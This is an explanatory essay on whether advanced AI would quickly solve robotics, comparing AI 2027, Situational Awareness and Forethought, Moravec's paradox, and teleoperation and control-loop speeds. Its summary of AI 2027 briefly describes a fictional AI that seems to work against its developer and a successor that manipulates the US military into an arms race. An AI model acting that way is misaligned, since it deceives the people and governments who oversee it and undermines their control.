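# Will powerful AI quickly solve robotics? The debate and its effect on AI forecasts

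## What is the singularity narrative, and why do robots matter to it?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history after which machines far more intelligent than people drive events, and people can no longer foresee or steer what happens. Most current accounts of how it could happen have three steps. First, AI systems take over AI research and improve AI quickly. The much more capable AI then solves robotics, producing machines that can do the physical work people do. Finally, those robots build factories, power plants and more robots, and the physical economy grows faster than it ever has. The robotics step usually gets the least explanation, but it matters because an AI without capable machines still needs people to lay its cables, run its chip factories and carry out its experiments.

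### From Good's argument to the three-step chain

The core of the singularity narrative comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. Good's argument leaves out the step between designing a better machine and having one. That step is small for software but large for robots, which have to be manufactured.

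Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made "singularity" the name for what would follow. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the change to be fast because of how people solve problems. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, which has to try things out in the world. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would outpace people in the same way. That reasoning works for problems that a simulation can settle, and much of the dispute over robotics is about how many of its problems are of that kind. Vinge also distinguished a mind that runs a human-level intellect at high speed from one that thinks in a better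 way. A mind that was only faster would still have to wait a month for the results of a month-long wear test.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* followed in 2005. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad credits Vinge and Kurzweil with bringing the idea to the public. Thorstad is a critic of the idea, but gives one of the more careful statements of it. He describes it as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until human history breaks with its past. Advocates have a very large gap in mind. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, so most advocates assume growth faster than exponential.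 Thorstad finds this badly supported, partly because good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

Thorstad disputes the claim that AI improving AI will lead to an intelligence explosion. Someone could fully accept that claim and still doubt that powerful AI will quickly solve robotics.

Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* describes the current form of the story, a widespread belief in the San Francisco AI scene that AI in data centres will soon take over intellectual labour and AI in humanoid bodies will soon take over physical labour, including building more humanoids. Scenarios such as AI 2027 set out this belief as a dated sequence of events. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* objects that these accounts predict very fast progress in robotics without specifying exactly what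 has to be solved.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from proponents at the research group Forethought, divides the singularity narrative into two feedback loops. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI so effectively that AI progress accelerates sharply. In an industrial explosion, automated factories and robots build more factories and robots, and physical output grows far faster than ever before. Forethought expects the industrial loop to start later because physical tasks are more varied than AI research tasks, people have recorded much less data about how to do them, and they involve real-world friction that virtual tasks avoid. It also expects the industrial loop to run more slowly at first, because a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, whereas millions of humanoid robots would take years to produce even with a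 perfected design.

Forethought's account ends in explosive growth, but the early gains need no new robots. At first, people do the physical work while AI directs them, watching through phone cameras and advising each worker in real time. Fully autonomous robot factories come next, and eventually nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that build a wide range of structures.

Three more terms describe the AI itself. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions, but the useful one here is AI that can do essentially all the work a person could do remotely, at a competitive cost. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Neither definition requires physical abilities, so both could exist in a world without useful robots. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial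 Revolution did. Whether it can do that without robots is an open question.

People already disagree about whether AGI has arrived. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the point when AGI was created. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, when run with a specialised software layer, and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral one. The test's organisers added that its closed puzzles do not capture the complexity of the real world, which robots have to handle.

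### The parts of a robot

A robot has a body, sensors, actuators and a policy. The body is the frame, joints and hands, or whatever the robot uses instead of hands. Sensors measure the surroundings and the robot's own state. Robots today rely mostly on cameras, and some also have laser rangefinders or sensors that track the position of their joints. Actuators turn energy into motion or force. In most humanoids they are electric motors, usually with gearboxes that reduce speed to increase turning force.

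A robot's policy is the program, now usually a trained neural network, that turns what the robot senses into movements. Policies vary in how much of the robot's control they handle. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models at several levels of control: setting each motor's force directly, writing a program to do so, training a new policy, and giving high-level commands to an existing policy. Some levels require much faster responses than others. Keeping a legged robot upright in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the language models could issue only one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulator between commands.

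Engineers therefore often put a slow planner on top of a fast policy. One common kind of fast policy is the vision-language-action model. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* traces its origin to 2023, when Google researchers took a language model that could also process images and trained it further on 130,000 demonstrations by robots. The model took in a camera image and an instruction, and it output numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. Epoch AI notes that the large majority of deployed industrial robots instead follow scripted or teleoperated routines.

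Teleoperation is control of a robot from a distance, by a person or by an AI in the person's place. It shows what a robot's hardware can do, separately from what its own control software can do. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a company event, apparently with human operators controlling them. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reasonably concludes that the hardware was good enough to tend bar but the software was not.

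Teleoperation is also used to teach robots. The roboticist Benjie Holson explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and engineers train a model on the recordings, after which the robot can do the task itself.

The main alternative is simulation. A virtual robot can practise a movement many times in seconds, for the price of computing time, and breaks nothing when it falls. Using the resulting policy on a physical machine is called sim-to-real transfer, and it works when the simulation closely matches reality. When the simulation does not match, the result is what Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the "blind gymnast" problem. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes robots that perform a practised routine beautifully until an unexpected kerb or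 small child gets in the way.

### Moravec's paradox

Robotics has long lagged behind other branches of AI, a pattern usually called Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) illustrates this with two tasks. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, but computers could do it in the 1950s. People can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph, which computers did not do as well until the 2010s.

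The observation came from disappointing laboratory results. Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot* that research groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs for pure reasoning already performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. Some twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon had desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, while a robot that could move the pieces was still complex and unreliable.

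Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and over that time large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. People are not very good at it in absolute terms, but they had nothing better to compare themselves with until computers came along. On this view, how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how much computation it takes.

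Moravec expected faster computers to close the gap. He predicted that the first general-purpose robots would need about a billion operations a second and would arrive between 2000 and 2010, cleaning bathrooms and cooking meals from fresh ingredients. Ordinary phones passed that speed long ago, but the robots did not arrive, so a lack of computing power cannot have been the only obstacle.

In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan offers a rival explanation. He argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox, and that it reflects which problems researchers find interesting. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Because researchers rarely discuss these tasks, the ones they do discuss make it look as if whatever is easy for people is hard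 for machines, and vice versa. Narayanan also points to computer vision, once a standard example of the paradox, where performance improved sharply around 2012 and 2013. Robotics could also improve suddenly, which would surprise anyone who takes comfort from its difficulty.

A more mundane explanation is the cost of equipment. A contributor to *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, a discussion on a robotics forum, estimated that experiments with a useful two-legged robot start at around $100,000, while anyone can develop software on a $2,000 laptop.

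The forecast depends on which of these explanations is right. A large supply of AI researchers would help a great deal if robotics is behind mainly because few people work on it, but less if it is behind because experiments are slow and expensive.

By late 2026, the paradox largely no longer applies to mobility. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing that summer, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, well under Usain Bolt's world record. The fastest robot a year earlier had needed more than 20 seconds. In Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg agrees that robots are very good at locomotion and acrobatics but says they are not close to humans in dexterity. Part of the reason is that a bag of chips changes shape when a hand closes on it, while a floor stays still under a robot's feet.

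Holson's own challenge shows how quickly robots are improving and how much they still can't do. In September 2025 Holson published 15 manipulation tasks, most of them trivial for an eight-year-old, such as opening doors and making a peanut butter sandwich. The startup Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within three and a half months, which astonished Holson. But the robot succeeded in only 52% of attempts and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. In January 2026 Holson set harder tasks, such as making a bed and hammering a nail. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any of them.

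Some of the ability of general-purpose AI models now carries over to robots. In tests by the evaluation group Robocurve, the success rate at placing a block in a bowl rose from 5% with Anthropic's Fable 5 to 95% with Astra. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, Astra briefly had the highest average of any model, including specialised robot models. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra excelled at tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles into the largest possible number, but struggled with those that needed precise movement. The best specialised models had the opposite strengths.

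A November benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis found much the same split in a simulated humanoid. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that all nine language models earned full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine. The robot shelved boxes only by pressing them between its palms, without closing its fingers around them. So the paradox still holds, but for a much narrower set of skills than in 1988. Robots remain weak at touching, gripping and handling things, and the jump from 5% to 95% suggests that even this weakness may not be permanent.

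### What "solving robotics" runs together

An AI that solved robotics would have to settle at least six questions, and they are not equally open to intelligence.

Of these, the recent results with language models bear on control, which is whether an AI can move an existing robot well enough and quickly enough to do useful work. A related question is where the training experience will come from. Language models began with an enormous stock of human writing, but no comparable record of human movement exists, so companies are building one. AgiBot, a Shanghai robot maker, runs a 3,000-square-metre "data factory", including a mock convenience store, where people operate robots by remote control and record them doing tasks.

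Robots are also limited by their bodies, however well AI controls them. Ludovic Righetti of New York University says that even dexterous robotic hands cannot match the sensitivity of human ones, which can find a single grain of sand by touch. How fast robot bodies could improve depends on hardware research. Inference Magazine accepts that powerful AI would help to discover materials and lay out sensors, but doubts that simulation can replace testing a part through a month of intense use. It sees the main question as how much of the design cycle can happen inside a computer, which extends Vinge's point about simulation to robot hardware.

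Once a robot has been designed, it still has to be manufactured, which is limited by factories, materials and time. Buyers also have to find it reliable, safe and cheap enough to put to work. Ordinary work still makes up less than half of the market. According to the research firm Counterpoint, over 60% of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 went to entertainment, research and data collection.

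Progress on one of these questions can help with another. Robots that people operate remotely can earn money while they gather training data, and a good planner may get useful work out of a clumsy gripper. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, expects a robot that can assemble others like itself in less than two years, because he thinks that once robots are reliably dexterous, the AI needed to chain their actions into complex tasks will already exist. His forecast is about control and training. Assembling a robot from parts is also much easier than making the parts, and Forethought itself doubts that individual robots will replicate themselves. It expects replication to take a whole array of machines in a set of factories, with some producing parts for the machines that produce parts for others.

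## What do fast-takeoff scenarios assume about robots?

A fast takeoff is a period of months or a few years in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who forecast one have written much more about how AI would improve AI than about robots, and some of their reasoning about robots appears only in footnotes. They disagree about how soon advanced robots would follow. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), they arrive within months of superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, allows a few years for this step. Forethought expects the industrial explosion to lag behind the intelligence explosion.

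### A million robots a month

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for the leading American AI developers. During 2027 its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at every task. The story then splits into two endings, depending on how a committee of company and government representatives responds to Agent-4, a system that seems to be working against the company. In the "race" ending, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4. In the "slowdown" ending, it votes to reassess, and OpenBrain builds safer systems.

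In the race ending, OpenBrain deploys a successor, Agent-5, internally in November 2027. By mid-2028 it is far beyond top human geniuses in every field. Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, while Chinese systems make the same case about the US in Beijing. Both governments create special economic zones where AI plans production without the usual red tape. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs move there for very high pay. By the end of 2028, about a year after AI overtook people, the factories produce a million new robots a month.

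Human workers do much of the factory building, and Agent-5 instructs them in every detail through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into making more capacity. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the zones' economy would double in about a year if it were autonomous, and faster in practice because it can trade with the ordinary economy. The zones still rely on people for labour and supplies, so showing that robots cannot yet build a factory unaided would not refute this part of the scenario.

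Robotics advances faster in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* than in the other ending. Both governments announce the zones in February 2028, two months before OpenBrain has superintelligence, though its best system already beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Robot design proceeds at "superhuman speed", and the bottleneck is buying and assembling equipment, then making and transporting the machines. By May, AI has made decades of design progress, and the new robots match or exceed human dexterity for most types of movement. They also pass Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test of entering an unfamiliar house and making a cup of coffee. The story doesn't explain what hands, sensors or motors make this three-month advance possible.

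The authors base their production figures on car manufacturing. American factories build about a million cars a month, so the authors reason that converting a tenth of those factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. That is more than all the humanoids made by May 2025, which Forethought puts at fewer than 100,000. In the story, projected production then rises to a million robots a month by mid-2028, half a year earlier than in the race ending. At one robot per car, that would take the capacity of the entire American car industry. Most robots weigh far less than a car, so the ratio could be too cautious, but the authors do not defend it.

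Their total includes self-driving vehicles and assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids. Many of the new machines are stationary and closer to machine tools. That makes the target easier to reach, but reaching it would be weaker evidence that AI had solved dexterity.

### The reasons for such speed

In a footnote to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues give three reasons why robot design could go so quickly. The AIs need "substantially less" real-world experience than human robotics experts would. They have also developed excellent simulations and methods of sim-to-real transfer. And by 2027 several companies, such as Tesla, have produced large fleets of robots, which supply far more data than robotics has ever had.

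The phrase "substantially less" comes with no number, and the claim about simulation describes a success without explaining how AI achieves it. The claim about fleets is easier to check. The supply of data is growing, but Counterpoint's shipment figures imply that fewer than half of the new robots are getting their experience from ordinary work.

AI 2027 bases its case for fast robot manufacturing on the Second World War, when countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks and redirected raw materials and transport to match. It describes a million superintelligences managing a similar conversion about five times faster than the wartime one. AIs would watch each worker through a phone camera and explain which part to install where, while other copies tracked every order with every supplier. In the scenario, OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion, so it can buy the factories with a fraction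 of a percent of its shares.

As a precedent, the authors cite a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. They take this "with a massive grain of salt". Without that discount, they would forecast much faster growth. They consider the factor of five a reasonable guess but say they are "very uncertain".

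Past demand shocks, such as wartime mobilisation and the rush to make drones for the war in Ukraine, provide a rough check. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* found that the most comparable shocks sped up the growth of production by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. That factor measures the speedup caused by a shock, whereas the one in *AI 2027* is a further speedup over wartime conversion, so the scenario needs a large improvement on a pace that was already exceptional. Better coordination could remove delays caused by poor planning, but it would do less to shorten the time a supplier needs to make a machine tool.

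The authors acknowledge that they can know little of this. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, and their median dates were somewhat later. They thought AI progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story, but they give no such range for robots. They compare forecasting a robot economy to asking the inventors of the steam engine how long a modern car factory would take to produce its own weight in cars. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reports that a journalist asked Kokotajlo what life would be like in 2030 and whether humanoid robots would fill the streets of Berkeley, and that he admitted he wasn't sure.

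The robot passages also have less research behind them than the rest of the AI 2027 scenario. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, scenario co-author Scott Alexander credits the supplementary forecasts with turning a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution to the debate. The five he names cover computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security, but not robots.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a critique on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". Surprises such as chip tariffs or a war over Taiwan can slow events down more than lucky breaks can speed them up. The critique acknowledges that the scenario's authors know this, and that adding any particular surprise would make the story less likely. But the problem is especially serious for a factory conversion, where one missing component can hold up a whole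 production line.

### Robotics as a problem for AI researchers

Aschenbrenner answered the robotics objection directly in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). The chapter's main forecast is AGI around 2027 and superintelligence in 2028, or perhaps a year later if parts of AI research prove hard to automate. Robots play no part in getting there, and Aschenbrenner notes that people may still be getting haircuts as usual while AI does all the AI research.

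Aschenbrenner once accepted that robotics would hold back AI's effects on the physical world, but came to see it as mainly a machine-learning problem, with hardware "well on its way to being solved". He suggests getting round the shortage of robot data by starting with a model that already handles images as well as text, then training it with synthetic data, simulation and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). If people have not solved robotics before AGI arrives, he thinks hundreds of millions of AI researchers very likely will.

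This is a substantial argument about control and training. If robots mainly lack a good learning method, a vast supply of researchers who are good at inventing such methods should help a great deal. General-purpose language models have also recently improved at robot tasks, which fits his view that they make a good base. But he offers no evidence about hands, sensors or durability, and the argument fails if a robot with better algorithms is still too weak or senses too little to do the job.

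Aschenbrenner is more careful about experiments in AI research than in robotics. He accepts that a million times as many AI researchers would not make research a million times faster, because they would share limited computing power for experiments. He considers ten times the current pace plausible. Robotics researchers also need physical tests, which he describes as fundamentally slower than simulated ones, but he makes no similar estimate for them. He expects physical testing, machine-learning work and the first ramp-up of production to add at most "a few years of delay" in total. Adding that delay to his dates for superintelligence suggests capable robots in the early 2030s.

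After that, he expects people to run factories at first, then AI to direct human labour, and finally swarms of robots to do everything. He pictures self-replicating robot factories quickly covering the Nevada desert. The economic argument is that each new factory today adds less than the last because there are only so many workers to staff them. Robots would remove that limit because factories could produce their own workforce. He thinks economic growth could reach 30% a year or more, though regulation and public resistance might slow it. This argument explains why general-purpose robots would matter so much, but gives no reason to expect them soon.

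### Why physical automation might lag

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote Forethought's note on the industrial explosion in May 2025, a month after *AI 2027* came out. They also expect robots to transform industry, but they give reasons for the order of events, which *AI 2027* simply narrates. They cite the shortage of data and the variety of physical work, and they compare how fast AI and robotics are improving. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. They guess that robot technology takes between one and four years to double in efficiency. They base this guess on figures from Goldman Sachs, which had forecast that robot costs would fall by 15–20% a year but later estimated that they had recently fallen by 40% a year.

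The comparison supports their conclusion only weakly. Their range for robots overlaps the figure for chips, so most of the gap comes from algorithms. If Aschenbrenner is right that robotics is mainly an algorithms problem, robotics would also benefit from that faster progress.

Their point about time lags is stronger. Developers can copy an AI system as soon as they have trained it, but building a complex factory takes longer than training an AI system. Davidson and Hadshar allow years for producing the first millions of humanoids. That is hard to reconcile with *AI 2027*, in which factories reach a million robots a month within a year, even though that figure includes machines other than humanoids.

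Yet Kokotajlo and colleagues say they basically agree with an earlier Forethought report on the industrial explosion, and Davidson and Hadshar also expect companies to turn existing factories over to robots. Both groups believe in the same feedback loop but differ over how quickly the existing economy could start it.

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how much physical output could rise while AI directs human workers. Bringing ordinary workers closer to the best might double output, running firms as well as the top ones might triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs might double it again. Together, these changes would raise physical output roughly tenfold with no advance in robots. They chose a cautious figure for firms because AI without advanced robotics would be slow to improve the equipment that firms use. The estimate still depends on nearly every worker and firm being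 able to approach the level of the best, with enough materials and machines to keep them all busy. But even half that gain would let people build robot factories much faster than they can now.

Davidson and Hadshar argue that robots could match people at all physical work, since the human body proves such abilities are possible. They also think it would be surprising if evolution had reached the physical limits. This is a good reason to expect capable robots eventually, but it does not help predict when they will arrive. They warn that any claim about the speed of an industrial explosion requires a great many assumptions.

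The feedback loop could still be strong after a slow start. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

### What would have to be solved

Jack Wiseman published *And then we get the robots* in Inference Magazine on 30 April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. The essay objects that fast-takeoff accounts never specify what has to be solved, and it gives two reasons why progress in AI would not simply carry over to robotics.

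Developers can test an automated AI researcher entirely inside a computer, but they must test a better learning algorithm for robots on real machines, which is expensive. Even if superintelligence produced perfectly realistic simulations and the best possible learning method for today's hardware, robots still couldn't do everything people can, because their hands are weaker and much less sensitive than human hands. Automating all physical work would therefore require better hardware, and developing it takes prototypes and experiments. This contradicts Aschenbrenner's claim that hardware is nearly solved.

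Wiseman's charge of vagueness is fair about some steps and not others, as a comparison of the three accounts shows.

| Question | *AI 2027* | Situational Awareness | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI learn to control robots well? | Gives brief reasons in a footnote | Argues for it, from the supply of AI researchers | Assumes it, but expects it after cognitive automation |
| Will robot bodies be good enough? | Assumes it, by May 2028 | Assumes it | Argues that it is possible, without a date |
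| Can factories make enough robots? | Argues for it, from car plants and wartime conversion | Allows time for it, without an estimate | Argues for it, from data on other industries |
| Will anyone put them to work? | Argues for it, from an arms race and waived regulations | Expects resistance, except where competition overrides it | Argues for it, from economic incentives |

Wiseman's objection is strongest on robot bodies, because none of the three accounts explains how the hardware would improve in the time available. In a review of *AI 2027* for Inference a week later, Wiseman recommended reading the scenario both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction. The dexterous robots of May 2028 make more sense as fiction, since little in the text leads up to them. Newer accounts cover the robotics step in more detail. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues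 that robots will proliferate once AI can do people's cognitive work.

However, Wiseman's essay asks whether robots could do "100% of human tasks", which is more than the early stages of these scenarios need. The robots in *AI 2027* manage most types of movement, and people in the factories do the rest under AI direction. Forethought likewise expects people to keep the tasks at which they have the greatest advantage until robots improve. Weak robot hands would limit how far automation could go without people, but AI could still expand industry with human help.

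One reader of the Inference Magazine essay proposed a sequence close to both sides' views. In it, superintelligence arrives while robots are still too few and too crude to replace people, so people build the factories and do the research needed for better robots. Each round of better research, robots, energy and computing hardware speeds up the next, until the loop no longer needs people. The reader expects a substantial delay before that point, because factories and power plants take years to build. *AI 2027* describes much the same loop but has it running within months. That timeline depends heavily on a guess that superintelligences could convert factories five times faster than people did in wartime.

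## Could a capable AI simply operate the robots that already exist?

In the early stages of the fast scenarios, people do the physical work and AI tells them how. AI might also operate robots itself. People already operate robots remotely and learn to do so quickly. An AI that learned as well as they do could use the same machines, and nobody would have to solve robotics as a separate problem. This is probably the best reply to the sceptics, because it doesn't depend on most of the inventions they say are missing.

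### The teleoperation argument

The sceptical essay in Inference Magazine describes AI researchers who invent better learning algorithms for robots and then have to wait for physical tests. A reader asked in a comment why the AIs would not just pilot the robots, arguing that people become good at using almost any teleoperated robot "after hours not years of practice". If AIs were not substantially better at it than people, the reader argued, there had been no true intelligence explosion.

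Suppose a cheap program could operate a robot exactly as well as a person can, given the same sensors, hours of practice and common sense. One commenter in *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thinks that manufacturing such robots would immediately become wildly profitable and that billions of them would exist within a few years.

As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

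1. With some hours of practice, a person can do a wide range of useful work through robots that exist now.
2. A sufficiently capable AI can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot at least as well as a person can.
3. That AI responds quickly enough, and runs cheaply enough, to sit at the controls.
4. So it can do the same range of work through the same robots, with no separate breakthrough in robotics.

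The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but it covers only work that people can do by remote control, which may be much less than all physical work. The forecast of billions of robots needs a further premise about how fast factories could make them.

### What a person at the controls can show

Binder points out that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that they went on to build underwater structures and perform surgery with remote-controlled machines. Willow Garage, an early developer of home robots, later showed that its two-armed PR2 could tidy a room under remote control.

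The best-known recent example is NEO, a $20,000 humanoid from the company 1X. In a trial for the Wall Street Journal, a remote operator wearing a virtual-reality headset used it to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from the fridge and fold laundry. An earlier NEO, operated the same way, cooked a steak dinner. The robots completed these tasks, though slowly and clumsily.

If a person can do a task by operating a robot remotely, as with Tesla's robot bartenders, the robot's body is good enough for that task. Failure is harder to interpret because the operator may see a delayed picture and feel little or nothing of what the robot touches, so the same body might manage the task under better control. Even experts can underestimate what existing robot bodies can do. Benjie Holson told Scientific American that he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors,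 but Physical Intelligence's robots did both by vision alone.

A teleoperated demonstration doesn't show whether an AI could control the robot, because a person supplied all the judgement. That person also had decades of practice with human hands, and an AI would need an equivalent. A short trial also doesn't show how often the robot would break down in a month of such work. The NEO tasks were light and didn't include digging a trench or using a power tool, but an industrial explosion would need a great deal of heavy construction and repair. The premise about existing robots therefore has good support for light work done slowly and for jobs with purpose-built machines, but much less for skilled trades.

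### Fast loops and slow models

A robot's software works in control loops. It reads the sensors, calculates a correction, sends it to the motors and starts again. How often it has to do this depends on how quickly things can go wrong.

Balance leaves a robot little time to correct errors. A standing robot behaves like an upside-down pendulum. If its centre of mass is one metre up, then in the simplest model a small lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.3 seconds. That interval is the square root of the centre of mass's height divided by the acceleration due to gravity. Without correction, a lean of one millimetre would grow to over a metre in 2.5 seconds, so the robot would have fallen by then. Contact also leaves little time. A hand moving at ten centimetres a second travels a millimetre in a hundredth of a second, which may be enough to crack an egg.

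The table compares the update rates of several systems. Helix 02, described in The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, controls a humanoid made by the company Figure. RT-2 is Google's vision-language-action model from 2023. The rates for legged robots and general language models come from Berman and colleagues.

| System | Updates per second | Time between updates |
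|---|---|---|
| Helix 02, balance | 1,000 | 1 millisecond |
| Helix 02, joint movements | 200 | 5 milliseconds |
| Legged robot, rate needed for real-time control | about 83 | 12 milliseconds |
| RT-2, largest version | 1–3 | 0.3–1 second |
| General language models, July 2026 | 0.2–0.4 | 2.5–5 seconds |

A general language model was thus 200 to 400 times too slow to keep a legged robot upright by itself, so developers usually pair a slow planner with a fast control policy. In Google's SayCan system of 2022, a language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, starting with finding a rag, and other software moved the robot. Figure's Helix 02 has three layers. A slow planner interprets language and chooses what to do, a faster network turns sensor readings into joint movements, and a small network trained on human motion makes the quickest corrections for balance. In a demonstration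 by Figure, a robot running Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes. The company did not publish an error rate or the number of attempts.

Another method is to plan movements in batches. Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, takes 73 milliseconds to plan one second of movement, so it can prepare the next batch while the robot carries out the current one. Understanding Robots reports that π0 has 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), whereas GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have trillions. Models small and fast enough to move a robot tend to be worse at planning and at coping with new settings.

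Human operators also depend on fast controllers. Someone steering a humanoid through a headset moves its hands while the robot's own software keeps it balanced. People take roughly a quarter of a second to react to what they see, so an AI pilot needs to match that speed, not make a thousand corrections a second. By this standard, the language models of July 2026 were only 10 to 20 times too slow. The comparison assumes a good fast controller exists. Walking controllers are widely available for most commercial four-legged robots, but no controller is as dependable for handling arbitrary objects.

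Berman and colleagues tested language models as supervisors of a specialised policy for a robot arm. The policy proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. On 40 standard tasks, the policy did worse with every language model than it did alone, partly because the models overruled good suggestions. On three new tasks that the policy could never finish alone, several language models sometimes succeeded, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved a significant share. A general model seems to help most where the policy has no relevant experience, which is also where an all-purpose robot would need help.

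Better connections between model and robot can save a lot of time without a better model. Laurente-Ticong reports an experiment in which Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. New control tools let Astra adjust the speed of movements and send several commands without pausing to reason after each one. Successes rose from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The average cost of the AI fell from $164.34 an attempt to $12.72. Even the lower figure is around $190 an hour, several times what most manual workers earn. The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly, so cost may be a temporary obstacle.

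Researchers disagree about whether large models will always need a specialised model alongside them. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks a single large model could become very good at both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton is more doubtful. Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes, and it is much too big to run on a robot, so the robot would still need a small local model in case its internet connection failed. The teleoperation argument can still hold if Shen is right, because the capable pilot and the good enough fast controller it requires can be separate programs.

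### Does skill at remote work carry over to machines?

The premise about learning is nearly true by the definition of AGI used here, because operating a robot from another room is remote work. But the definition doesn't change how soon AI will gain that ability. Forecasts of AGI that rely on progress in coding and mathematics may actually be forecasts of an AI that can do nearly every office job but still handles objects clumsily when it operates a robot.

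Binder gives a reason to expect AI to become able to operate robots at about the same time as it becomes able to do all remote jobs. Remote jobs range from mechanical engineering to animation, and doing all of them takes real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and the ability to keep learning. He argues that a system with those skills, even one that isn't superintelligent, has what it needs to operate machinery. The argument is weakest on speed. An engineer can spend ten minutes working out how a part will move, but someone holding a slipping plate has a fraction of a second to react. Many remote jobs require a good understanding of physical objects, but far fewer require anyone to act on it that quickly.

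"Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way," says Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at MIT, in an article quoted in the forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*. In *Robot-Use Agents*, his MIT colleague Phillip Isola (2026) lists the usual objections to using language models in robotics, that they respond too slowly and have a poor grasp of space and of cause and effect, but writes that these limitations "are starting to melt away" with models such as Fable and Astra.

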